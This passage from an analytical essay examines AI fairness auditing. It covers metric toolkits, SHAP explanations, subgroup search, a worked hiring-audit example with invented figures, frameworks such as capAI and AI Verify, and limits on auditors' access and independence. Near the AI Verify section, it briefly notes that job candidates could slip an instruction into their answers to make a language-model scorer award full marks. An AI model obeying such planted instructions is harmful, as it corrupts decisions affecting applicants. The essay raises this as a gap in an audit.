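| AI Fairness 360 | Average odds difference | Mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates | −0.04 | 0 |
| Aequitas | Predicted prevalence disparity | Women's selection rate ÷ men's | 0.65 | 1 |
| Aequitas | False negative rate disparity | Share of qualified women rejected ÷ share of qualified men rejected | 1 | 1 |
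| Aequitas | False positive rate disparity | Women's false positive rate ÷ men's | 0.23 | 1 |

Several of these metrics are the same calculation under different names, but others present the same facts quite differently. The gap in false positive rates looks small as an average odds difference of −0.04 and large as a disparity of 0.23. Averaging can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. If a system favoured women by 0.1 on one rate and men by 0.1 on the other, its average odds difference would be zero, while Fairlearn's version, which takes the larger gap, would be 0.1.

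Saleiro and colleagues let data scientists and policymakers try Aequitas before its release, and both groups complained that they got lost among the metrics. The researchers then added a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a metric. The first question is whether the user cares about representation or errors. If the employer chooses representation and wants selection in proportion to the number of applicants, the tree leads to selection rates, and the system fails at 0.65. If the employer chooses errors, the next questions are whether the decision helps or punishes people and whether it affects only a very small share of them. An interview helps people, and the system selects a third of all applicants, so the tree leads to the false negative rate, where the system passes. Whether the system passes therefore depends on the employer's first answer, given before Aequitas processes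 any applications.

The 0.8 threshold does not settle the question either. Fairlearn's documentation warns that the four-fifths rule has no validity outside US employment law. Even there, a low ratio is only initial evidence, which a court would weigh with the circumstances of the case. The reasons for the threshold therefore do not apply when a lender or hospital adopts it.

*Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), written by the toolkit's maintainers, states that nobody can guarantee a system's fairness, because the sources of unfairness are partly social, and that the right response to an assessment may be not to use the system. Their guide has four steps, and the first two, identifying the types of harm and the groups at risk, come before any calculation. The maintainers thus concede a good deal to people who would start from a framework.

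Still, the tools can be useful to outsiders. *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023), a German overview of fairness methods, notes that Aequitas suits external auditors because it needs only a test dataset with the true outcomes and the system's predictions. The auditor therefore doesn't need access to the model.

Published results also let readers check an audit's conclusions. One system that Saleiro and colleagues audited predicted which patients of an HIV clinic would drop out of care, so that staff could offer them help. They compared it with rules meant to mimic a clinician's judgement, using the false omission rate, the share of people who needed help among those the system passed over. The rate was lower with the model than with the rules, falling from 10 to 8.9 per cent for men and from 6.4 to 5.7 per cent for women, so the model missed fewer people. The researchers also called it less biased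 than the rules. They defined bias as a ratio between groups, and the ratio between white and African-American patients did fall, from 1.39 to 1.19. But men's rate was still 1.56 times women's, the same as under the rules.

Anyone with the four pairs of percentages can work this out. In another audit, of a system that predicted who would reoffend, the researchers reported that the city's existing method was more biased but left out the detailed figures for lack of space. The case for measurement is much weaker when, as here, readers cannot check the figures.

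Repeating a test may give a different result. Bellamy and colleagues randomly split their datasets 25 times and retrained the models each time. In their main example, which used census data, the fairness metrics varied much more between splits than accuracy did. An auditor who reports an impact ratio of 0.79 as a failure, or 0.81 as a pass, should therefore say how much the ratio might change with a different sample.

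### Explaining a single score

Metrics for groups do not show why the system gave a rejected applicant a low score, so auditors often use SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team's members and the score as their winnings.

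The contribution of feature i, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score the model would give, on average, if it knew only the features in S. The second bracket is therefore what feature i adds once the features in S are known. The first bracket is a weight. If someone revealed the features one at a time in random order, it would be the probability that exactly those in S came before i.

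With two features, each weight is one half. Suppose the model scores an applicant 0.30 when given neither feature, 0.50 when given experience alone, 0.40 when given postcode alone, and 0.70 when given both.

| Order | Experience adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Postcode first | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.15** |

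The two contributions add up to 0.40, the difference between the full score and the starting score. Together the features add 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this extra 0.10 equally between them, which is a reasonable convention.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP typically fills the gap with values from other people and averages the scores. The contributions an auditor sees therefore depend on who those people are. An applicant's experience may count in her favour when she is compared with all applicants, but against her when she is compared with those who got the job. The number of feature sets also doubles with each added feature. Twenty features give more than a million sets, so the software usually has to approximate the contributions or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

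The example does not settle whether postcode stands in for a protected trait such as ethnicity. The 0.15 shows how much this applicant's postcode raised her score, but not why postcodes help the model to predict. The contribution would be the same whether people who live near the warehouse arrive on time or most residents of the area belong to an ethnic group that past managers preferred. If the vendor had left ethnicity out of the model, it would not appear in the explanation, which could be falsely reassuring. Anyone with enough control over a model can also make explanation tools give a misleading account of it.

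To investigate the postcode, the auditor needs data on the applicants' ethnicity. She can then measure how well postcode predicts ethnicity, and retrain the model without it. If the impact ratio between ethnic groups rises and accuracy hardly falls, postcode was contributing little that the employer could defend.

US lenders do something like this routinely. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how financial institutions test their models for discrimination. Reviewers typically begin by reading the list of features and asking whether each has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then check statistically whether any feature closely tracks a protected trait. According to one regulator, institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and ban the red ones from models.

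If a model still produces a disparity, most of the interviewees' institutions remove one feature at a time and retrain. This method can fail because another feature, such as the distance to the workplace in the hiring case, may carry much the same information as the one removed. A few instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those whose performance is within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

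Lenders are reluctant to ask customers about race, so many estimate it statistically from surnames and addresses. This works well enough for testing, which is evidence of how much a postcode can reveal about a person's race.

### Finding groups that nobody thought to compare

Defenders of frameworks say that people have to think of a group before they can test how a system treats it. FairVis, which Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues presented in 2019, partly addresses this objection. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands already make 40 combinations, and a system can treat women and older people acceptably on average but still fail older women.

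To look for such failures in FairVis, users can choose features and have the software generate every combination, or they can have it suggest subgroups. To make suggestions, FairVis first clusters people with similar records. It then finds the features that hardly vary within each cluster, so a cluster in which nearly everyone is female and divorced becomes the subgroup "divorced women". Finally, it ranks the subgroups by a metric the user chooses.

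Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*, demonstrate FairVis on census records, with a model that predicts who has a high income. The display has a row for each metric, with each subgroup marked at its score. The false negative rate, here the share of high earners whom the model wrongly predicts to be low earners, is higher for black women than for women or black people in general. Clicking on the subgroup shows that it contains 1,555 people, about 10 per cent of whom have a high income. FairVis also suggests divorced women and unmarried women as groups with a high false negative rate, which an auditor who had planned to compare only sexes and races would probably have missed.

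A search through many groups will also find differences that are due to chance. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. FairVis has a slider that hides groups below a chosen size, which removes some of the noisiest results, but the auditor should still test any suspicious subgroup on new data before reporting it. The search is also limited to what the data contain. It could find carers with gaps in their employment history only if the records showed those gaps, and it would never find the applicant a data broker had confused with someone else.

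With 40 groups and four metrics, a table has 160 numbers, and a reader has to scan them all to find an outlier. A chart makes the outlier easy to see, and a dashboard also lets the reader click on it, change the metric or split the group further. Charts also reach people who would not read program output. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* that six of 11 participants commented on how useful Fairlearn's dashboard was. One had felt uncomfortable with Fairlearn until the dashboard showed what the toolkit was doing. Others expected the dashboard to help them convince managers. Fairlearn's developers had by then stopped work on it, and users now draw their own plots.

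Dashboards are convenient, but their designers make choices on the user's behalf. IBM's team first planned a web demonstration that would let visitors choose a dataset, one or two traits to check, and a single metric from a list of up to five. This overwhelmed even people who knew AI well. In the final version, visitors choose only a dataset and see five metrics, each shown as a bar with a coloured band marking the values considered fair. This version is much easier to use, but visitors who see a bar inside the band may not ask who set the band's limits.

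Lenders and Calders examined six interactive tools, including FairVis and the web version of Aequitas, against a checklist of what auditors had asked for in earlier interviews. The tools often gave too little help with complex biases, such as those against combinations of traits, and with understanding what caused a bias. Some were only prototypes that worked with a single dataset.

### What people do with the tools

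Most early research on fairness toolkits asked practitioners for their opinions. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises several of these projects. In one, 20 machine-learning practitioners wanted toolkits that were easier to use and covered more kinds of model. Another involved 33 practitioners in ten teams at three organisations.

Deng and colleagues instead observed 11 people who had met fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each participant first built a model to predict which pupils needed extra tutoring, using data on about 650 pupils in Portuguese secondary schools. They then explored two toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and tried one of them on their own model while thinking aloud.

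Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and most of them tried to make the model fair simply by removing or ignoring sensitive features, without considering whether the remaining features might act as proxies. Most participants copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason about what a particular metric or choice of group would imply. Of the seven who set out to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category after noticing that the toolkits handled categories better. This complicates the case for starting from measurement, because the available tools changed the question participants were trying to answer.

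The participants were beginners with about an hour to spend, and experienced users might do better. But the accompanying survey suggests that many workplaces would not have corrected the beginners' mistakes. Only five of the 31 practitioners who answered the question said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness, and 14 of the 24 who reached the last question agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution.

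Explanation tools had a similar problem. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more as they used SHAP and another interpretability tool to look for faults in data and models. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. So a user who says that a dashboard makes her more comfortable may not understand the system any better.

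Research since 2025 has shifted from first impressions of tools to how long they last. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 60 fairness projects on the code-sharing site GitHub (its own totals range from 50 to 62) and found that 53 per cent became inactive within three years. Projects backed by industry or other non-academic organisations were maintained most steadily. Fairlearn is still active, with a new version in June 2026 according to piwheels' *fairlearn*, a package listing. An abandoned tool may still calculate a ratio correctly, but it can stop working with newer software, and an auditor then has to repair it before repeating an old test.

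The interviews by Black and colleagues are the best recent evidence on measurement as routine work. Everyone they spoke to at an institution covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for compliance, and almost all thought they had to test their models. They assess each model's risk and analyse most deeply those that decide who gets a loan or at what price. Common metrics include the impact ratio and the standardised mean difference (the gap between two groups' average scores relative to the spread of scores). They also routinely check for proxies, which the beginners in 2022 had not thought to do. The researchers found some interviewees through their own contacts, and the interviewees were describing their own work, so actual practice may be worse than they reported.

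Even these experienced teams disagree about what to measure. One institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with that group's past defaults, and considers the model low-risk if it makes the disparity no worse. But if bad loan terms caused some of those defaults, that harm becomes part of the baseline for acceptable performance. An engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, even though the law protects other traits.

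There is also no agreed limit on how much performance a lender should give up for a fairer model. Some modellers insist that the fairer model perform exactly as well as the original. One interviewee had heard them argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance score was meaningful. Another asked why a firm would refuse to lose 2.5 or 5 per cent of a model's performance to reduce a disparity when it tolerates a similar decline before retraining the model. The business side usually makes the final decision, and it may keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

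At many lenders, model builders aren't allowed to see data on race or sex, because the firm fears they would use it illegally. One engineer said that when a model fails its test, the builders can be told to change it without being shown the analysis, so they don't know what to change. One institution now gives its model builders an automatic bias check that keeps the underlying data hidden. The institution limits how often they can run the check, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out much of the hidden information from the results.

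## The case for putting tools inside a framework

A lender that limits how often its model builders may run a bias check has put a tool inside a small framework, because someone had to decide who may use the check and under what rules. In 2021, Mökander, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi recommended doing this on a larger scale. Because auditing tools were "often employed in isolation", they wanted a single process that covers every stage of a system's development and examines the reasons for its decisions, the workings of its source code and the effects of its outputs.

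Each of these examinations can help explain the results of another. If the hiring system selects few women, the auditor can look in the code for the feature responsible and then ask the employer why the system uses it.

Minkkinen and colleagues reached a similar view while studying how to audit AI systems continuously. They suggested placing a set of specific tools within one overarching framework, and expected the tools to be most valuable when the framework put their output in context. They thought the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, could serve as that framework. The Act would require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch, but it largely did not specify how.

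Both proposals rest on reviews of existing frameworks and tools, and neither group compared combined audits with separate ones. Minkkinen and colleagues call their proposal a hypothesis. People who have done this kind of work also describe a messier process than the nested picture, which suggests that instructions go down from the framework to the tools and results come back up.

### Risk assessment and bias testing

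*Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, by Hasan, Brown and colleagues, draws on four years of examining AI systems for clients of BABL AI, a consultancy. They call this work assessment rather than auditing because the client commissions it for its own benefit and gets advice along with the findings. Confidentiality agreements kept them from describing real cases, so their examples are invented. The paper is good evidence of how practitioners work, but weaker evidence that their method catches more harm than another would.

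The broad half of the method is an ethical risk assessment. The assessors first list every harm they can find in research, press reports and conversations with the people involved, without yet judging which ones matter. To rank the harms, they then multiply each one's magnitude by its likelihood and do the same for the closest alternative without AI. A harm that human recruiters cause just as often would rank lower, unless the system concentrates it on one group.

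Bias testing, the narrower part of the audit, needs data that resemble the real conditions of use, labels for race, sex and other traits (ideally from the people themselves), and enough cases in the groups that matter. Small vendors often lack such data, but they can use the risk assessment to decide which failures to look for and at least write synthetic applications to test for those. For example, they might test whether the model uses school names or hobbies as proxies for social class. The test results also affect the risk assessment, because nobody can finish ranking the harms without knowing how often they occur.

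An assessor who can choose a new metric after seeing the results may be tempted to keep choosing until the system passes. Hasan and colleagues therefore agree on the tests with the client after the risk assessment and don't change them afterwards. They also choose the test data in advance, and reconsider that choice only if they repeat the deliberation and document it. They recommend that one person select the data and another run the tests, though their own team was too small to do this.

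Some of the problems they encountered had no technical fix. Harm to users often came from misunderstandings that clear, timely communication could have prevented. A team that only ran tests might have kept adjusting a model that already worked.

### The hiring audit from start to finish

The same approach can carry the employer's audit through the eight steps of an impact assessment. The figures are again invented.

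The auditor and the employer first agree that the subject of the audit is the scoring model for warehouse jobs as it ran in March, and that the model's purpose is to find applicants who can do the work safely. The baseline is discrimination law plus a limit on wrongful rejections. They also agree that if the result is bad, the head of recruitment can suspend the system and the vendor must retrain it. No software can make these choices, but the vendor's model card supplies evidence for them. If the card shows that the vendor designed the model for office jobs, the auditor has to ask whether the employer should be using it for warehouse jobs at all.

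Next the auditor works out who could be harmed. She interviews applicants, recruiters and warehouse supervisors, and lists women, older people, carers with gaps in their employment, and anyone a data broker might confuse with someone else. She then runs a subgroup search on last year's applications with a tool such as FairVis, which adds women over 50 to the list. She goes back to the interviews to find out what might be happening to these women.

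She then writes down the metrics and limits before running any test. Because the main harm is wrongful rejection, she compares true positive rates and allows a gap of at most five percentage points between groups. An impact ratio below 0.8 will also require an explanation. Recruiters who haven't seen the scores judge which applicants are qualified, and a toolkit such as Fairlearn calculates the metrics.

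On the 400 applications from the earlier example, the true positive rate is 0.70 for both sexes, so the system meets the main limit. But the impact ratio is 0.65, and the auditor has to find out why. SHAP shows that employment gaps pulled down the scores of many rejected women. The recruiters had also treated such gaps as disqualifying, because the job description requires two unbroken years of warehouse experience. The supervisors say that two years of experience matter for safety, even if there is a break in them.

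This sends the auditor back to the start, because the requirement does not serve the purpose everyone agreed on. The employer drops the word "unbroken", and the recruiters judge the same 400 applications again.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified under the original requirement | 100 | 70 |
| Selected by the system | 70 (0.70) | 49 (0.70) |
| Qualified under the corrected requirement | 110 | 100 |
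| Selected by the system | 72 (0.65) | 50 (0.50) |

The system's decisions have not changed, but the gap is now 15 points, three times the limit. The toolkit could not have found this alone, because it took the recruiters' judgements as given. Reading the job description might have raised the question, but without the test nobody would have known how much it mattered. Although this change of standard counted against the vendor, a later one might favour it, so the auditor also records why she made the change after seeing a result.

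The vendor retrains the model without data on employment gaps, and the auditor tests it on 400 new applications in case the vendor has tuned it to the old ones. The model selects 78 of 200 men and 66 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 0.85, and the true positive rates are within two percentage points of each other, so it meets both criteria. But with so few applicants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.65 to 1.10, and the auditor cannot rule out that the ratio is as low as it was before the retraining.

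If the recruiters would reject even more good applicants than the system does, the employer might still resume using the system, provided the auditor repeats the test after 2,000 more applications. If selection rates stay the same, the interval would then be about 0.75 to 0.95, which is narrower but still includes 0.8.

The auditor has no test for cases where a data broker confuses an applicant with someone else, but she can require the employer to show applicants the outside data it holds on them and to correct mistakes. If several people complain in the same month, she returns to the third of the eight steps and examines the vendor's data sources again.

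The last step is monitoring. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, from the UK's data protection authority (the ICO), describes an employer whose chat-based tool gives candidates a green, amber or red result. There was no evidence that the employer periodically checked the tool's decisions for accuracy or bias, and it did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to people with a red score. The warehouse employer could use software to recalculate the ratios every month. It could also send recruiters a few randomly chosen candidates with low scores. If the recruiters want to hire many of them, the auditor has to return to testing. Minkkinen and colleagues advise keeping such automatic checks simple and transparent, because an opaque one would itself need an audit.

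Commercial hiring audits already combine some of these parts. In July 2025 BABL AI audited the pymetrics assessment, a set of games that the vendor Harver now sells as its Soft Skills Platform. The audit report, reproduced in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, has sections on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment, and the system passed all three. The selection rates were 0.545 for 164,014 men and 0.540 for 119,242 women, and the lowest impact ratio by race was 0.91. Harver did the testing and BABL AI checked it. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes the same division of labour in an audit that BABL AI signed a year later.

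These numbers are reassuring, but the auditors counted everyone above the 50th percentile as "selected". That cutoff is only the default, which customers can change, and an employer that interviews only the top tier can't tell from the report what its own ratio would be. The auditors did not cover age or disability, and they state that they did not certify the model as "bias-free". Harver's summary for customers nevertheless presents the audit as ensuring that its tools are "fair and unbiased".

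### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and released its software as open source a year later. It combines technical tests of the model with process checks, in which an organisation provides documents as evidence of what it did. For example, the hiring vendor might have to document why it chose a particular fairness metric, which the software would then calculate. AI Verify covers eleven principles, but as first released it had technical tests only for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight, including accountability and human oversight, an auditor had only the documents.

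AI Verify's original software was for models that classify cases or predict numbers. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit body under Singapore's media and technology authority, launched a pilot in February 2025 to learn how to test generative AI. Under the rules set out in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, an outside firm had to test each application, and the exercise had to focus on technical testing rather than "process compliance". The pilot therefore did not try out the combination of technical tests and process checks that distinguishes AI Verify.

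It matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. AI Verify Foundation reports that 16 of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them in a trial version or with a limited group of users. The applications included a coding assistant, a scam checker and a system that summarises medical reports. More than two-thirds had a human in the loop.

Although the pilot left out process checks, its main findings support combining frameworks and tools, because the testers still had to make decisions that a framework would cover. According to AI Verify Foundation, risk depended heavily on context, since a clinic can tolerate fewer errors than a customer service chatbot. Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers also found human experts essential at every stage, from designing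 the tests to interpreting the results.

AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI examined a hiring tool from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up. The tool uses a language model to score candidates' answers to three interview questions. Fairly AI began with a risk assessment based on ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, then chose tests and criteria for each risk. For bias, it invented candidates of different sexes and races, gave them all the same answers, and required an impact ratio of at least 0.8. For quality, it required good sample answers to score above the mean and bad ones below it, and compared the scores with those of another company's model. For privacy, reviewers checked that the questions did not ask about age, and software scanned the model's summaries and reasoning for mentions of age.

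The procedure is sensible, but the threshold does not suit the bias test. The four-fifths rule was meant for real applicants, who differ in many ways besides sex and race. In this test the answers are identical, so any consistent gap must come from the candidate's profile. A model that scored the same answers 15 per cent lower for one race would have a ratio of 0.85 and pass. A limit much closer to 1, with some allowance for random variation, would make more sense.

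OECD's *FairNow NYC bias audit with synthetic data*, a case study of a similar audit, says that invented candidates may lack some of the nuance and variability of real ones. A test with fixed answers will not show whether the model gives lower scores for the phrasing of people who learned English late.

Fairly AI also excluded security because the tool is for internal use. But candidates write the text that the model reads, and one could slip in an instruction to award full marks. The case study describes practical difficulties, such as deciding how often to repeat a test when the model's scores vary, but gives no results.

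After the pilot, the foundation consulted on a "Starter Kit" of voluntary testing guidelines and planned to build the guidelines and the pilot's lessons into its open-source tools for generative AI. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit at that stage covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. An auditor of Mind Interview's tool would still have needed to find a test for unequal scores elsewhere.

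### capAI's three documents

Floridi and colleagues designed capAI mainly for providers that have to check their own high-risk systems against the EU's AI Act, and wrote the first version for the draft law of early 2022. Its core is the internal review protocol, which has nine items on design, 11 each on development and evaluation, seven on operation and two on retirement. Each of the 40 items has a designated respondent. A senior manager answers seven, mostly about the organisation's values and who is responsible for upholding them. The project manager answers 15, the product owner 12 and the data scientist six.

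Some items cover the same question at different stages. In item 8, the project manager confirms that the team has defined performance criteria, which for the hiring system would include the five-point limit on the gap in true positive rates. Later items cover whether the model meets these criteria in training, testing and live use. In item 23, the data scientist confirms that she has tested the model on extreme values and protected attributes. She would use a toolkit such as Fairlearn for these tests. For the next two items, she has to identify patterns of failure and deal with the main ones. But capAI does not prescribe a metric or limit for item 23, and asks only for a "short description" of performance as supporting information.

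The other two documents are for outsiders. The summary data sheet contains registration details for an EU database, such as the provider's name, the system's purpose and the countries where it is on the market. The optional external scorecard covers purpose, values, data and governance. Customers can use it to find out, for example, whether the system uses protected attributes, where to complain and when the next review is due.

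Neither document has an entry for an error rate or an impact ratio. Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a numerical risk score to the scorecard, but a rejected applicant who read both documents would still not learn how often the system selects women. capAI keeps that result in the internal protocol, which has restricted access, although the provider may disclose it in a legal dispute.

### Three layers for language models

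Suppose the vendor's next version uses another company's language model to read applications. The vendor cannot inspect how that company trained the model, and the company cannot foresee every use of it. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate audits of the developer, the model and the application built on it, with independent auditors for each.

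The governance audit examines the developer. The auditors review its management and quality control, record how it built and tested the model, and establish who is responsible if something goes wrong. They need access to the developer's staff, documents and facilities.

The model audit takes place after initial training and before release. Mökander and colleagues suggest examining at least performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, and name tools for each. For truthfulness, they mention TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and warn that a model with a good score may still be unreliable in a specialised field. An auditor today would choose newer tests, but the procedure doesn't depend on particular ones.

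The application audit examines the vendor's product. Auditors check whether its purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended. They also assess its effects on people before launch and monitor those effects afterwards. According to Mökander and colleagues, this is the right layer for assessing discrimination because what counts as unjust depends on the context and the jurisdiction.

The auditors are meant to use one another's findings. If the model audit shows that the model often misreads non-standard English, the application auditor should check whether the vendor has allowed for this, and test the application on warehouse applicants. If those applicants still get low scores, the results should go back to the developer, which can revise the model and its model card. The governance auditor then checks whether the developer has any process for handling such feedback. This last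 check may be the most useful, since a small vendor can complain about a model but usually can't retrain it.

### Cost, missing tools and convenient tools

The most obvious objection is the expense. Hasan's team had backgrounds in philosophy, law, human rights, organisational ethics, statistics and machine learning. The three-layered approach needs people who understand corporate governance, others who can evaluate models, and specialists in each field of application. A small employer can hardly afford all this expertise, and Mökander, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi acknowledged in 2021 that auditing costs could burden smaller companies more.

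Defenders can reply that not every system needs a full audit, and that companies can share much of the work. One audit of a model can serve every vendor that builds on it, and one audit of a vendor can serve all its customers. Sharing would save a lot of money, but a shared audit covers only the conditions the auditors tested. In the Harver case, an employer that changed the default setting would still need its own calculation.

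Other critics point out that many steps have no tool. No program can tell whether the head of recruitment will actually suspend the system, or find every mistake in a data broker's files. Defenders answer that a framework at least makes the gap visible, because someone has to write down that no test exists, whereas a person who only runs a toolkit may never notice. That is true if the auditor is candid, but a procedure that accepts a "short description" as evidence can also let an auditor obscure the lack of a test. A good report would therefore mark which conclusions rest on measurements and which on documents or interviews.

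The hardest objection to answer is that the available tools may determine what auditors examine. Fairly AI took its bias criterion from a New York City law that requires audits to cover sex and race. Its plan mentioned age only as something the system should not ask about, and included no test of whether older candidates got lower scores. Mökander and colleagues even require a model audit to examine characteristics that existing tools and methods can assess, because a vague finding about a model is of little use to the people who build on it. But this requirement could leave a serious risk unexamined for years because nobody has developed a test for it.

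The best approach is to list the harms before looking at the tools, as Hasan and colleagues do, and to keep the harms that nobody can yet measure on the list. Mökander and colleagues do something similar by leaving discrimination to the application audit. However, they would make the governance and model audits obligatory and use application audits more selectively. A hiring vendor that had not undergone an application audit could then cite two completed audits further up the chain, neither of which covered how its product treats applicants.

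## The case that neither is enough without access, independence and consequences

The warehouse employer's audit uncovered a 15-point gap because everyone cooperated. The employer handed over the applications, the supervisors answered questions, and the head of recruitment had agreed in advance to suspend the system if the result was bad. Critics of AI auditing doubt that such cooperation is common. If the vendor had kept the system's decisions secret, the auditor would have had little data to analyze with Fairlearn. If the vendor had hired her and set the questions, she might never have read the job description. A confidentiality agreement could have kept the result from the vendor's other customers, and an employer that had promised nothing could have ignored the report.

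A better framework or toolkit would not necessarily have helped in any of these cases. An audit produces information, and the critics argue that accountability also requires someone who can obtain that information, publish it and act on it. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) includes accountability in its definition of an audit, which excludes studies that measure fairness in the abstract. The paper draws on 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, law firms, regulators and other fields, and concludes that only some audits lead to the intended accountability.

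### Many tools for evaluation, few for the rest

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, examined which tools exist for auditors and what auditors still lack. In August 2022 they went through academic audits, news articles, government reports, law firms' papers and existing lists, and found 148 tools. They grouped these by use, searched Google and GitHub for more in groups that had few, and followed references from one tool to the next. By September 2023 they had 390 tools. The version published in 2025 covers 435.

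They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit. The counts below come from the 390-tool version.

| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems to examine and harms to look for | 45 | AI Incident Database |
| Standards identification and management | Settle the principles and norms for the audit | 194 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
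| Transparency infrastructure | Examine models or data through access that the company provides | 13 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Data collection | Gather evidence about how a system treats people | 43 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a system's behaviour | 126 | Fairlearn |
| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 | Google's Facets |
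| Advocacy | Organise a response to the harms | 14 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The rows add up to 437, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for most stages, but in both sets nearly three quarters of the entries are for standards or performance analysis.

The count for standards is so high partly because Ojewale and colleagues class frameworks as tools. Their definition covers any software, service, framework or other artefact that people use to audit AI systems. They chose it to avoid suggesting that accountability is a technical problem with a technical solution. Under the 2021 definitions, many of the standards entries would count as frameworks, or only as baselines. Seventy-five are statements of principle, and 41 are checklists and similar self-assessments. Only 8 per cent include code or data. Without the statements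 of principle, performance analysis would be the stage with the most entries.

The concentration of tools shows what people have built and published, which may differ from what auditors need. Journalists can tell the public about a biased system through newspapers, which aren't in the database, so having only two communication tools may be less of a gap than it appears. I worry more about the standards stage, where only six tools help the people affected by a system take part in setting the standard.

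The researchers also searched in English and found mostly Western tools. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later summary of more than 400 tools, still finds too little support for discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy. It also finds that many evaluation tools work in only one language and ignore the context of use.

Even the well-supplied stages have weaknesses. About 30 per cent of the performance tools are proprietary, compared with 22 per cent of all tools, so outsiders often can't check their methods. Few tools test whether a product works, rather than whether it is fair or explainable. There is also little evidence that the tools improve AI systems. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) examined 37 publications and found that most evaluations consider whether a tool is easy to use but not whether it changes how people develop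 AI.

### What auditors lacked

Ojewale and colleagues also held 27 interviews with 35 people who conduct audits or build tools for them. The interviewees worked for 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and campaign groups. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and referrals, so the interviewees may share the researchers' concerns more than auditors in general do.

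Access to data was among the problems the interviewees mentioned most. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," said one auditor from a civil society group, who added that companies mostly let in people willing to say nice things about the technology. Some platforms offer outsiders controlled access to their systems, but they can raise the price or withdraw the access. They may also require auditors to say in advance what they want to test, which gives them time to prepare.

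Auditors can instead collect the evidence independently, by writing programs that copy data from websites, by creating artificial user accounts, or by asking real users to donate their data. The work is slow because the programs break whenever a site changes, and it can provoke retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its political advertising with donated data. The company at first suggested that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but backtracked after the commission called the statement inaccurate.

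Several interviewees feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, but it contains no clear exemption for auditors, and platforms can still sue over a breach of their terms of service. One journalist described needing a lot of legal advice before launching one tool.

The same journalist wanted platforms to be required to provide a standard interface for outside testing, but distrusted access on the companies' own terms and warned that "inside access can actually be a trap". An auditor admitted by a company sees what the company chooses to show, while the outputs are what affect people's lives. That is a good reason to protect independent data collection, but inside access is still useful. An outsider who sent invented applications to the warehouse system might have found that it penalised employment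 gaps, but would not have discovered that the employer's own job description did the same.

Some auditors needed more than data. A government auditor said 90 per cent of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and the researchers found no tool designed to help auditors with this. They also found no public registry of audit reports. One interviewee thought designing the consequences and penalties should matter as much as designing the audit.

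### Who counts as independent

The auditors with the best access tend to be the least independent. Researchers often distinguish first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by people with no contract with the company. Birhane and colleagues count both staff and contractors as internal auditors. By their definition, even the "independent auditors" whom large online platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act are internal, and so is a consultancy that a vendor of hiring tools pays to check its tests.

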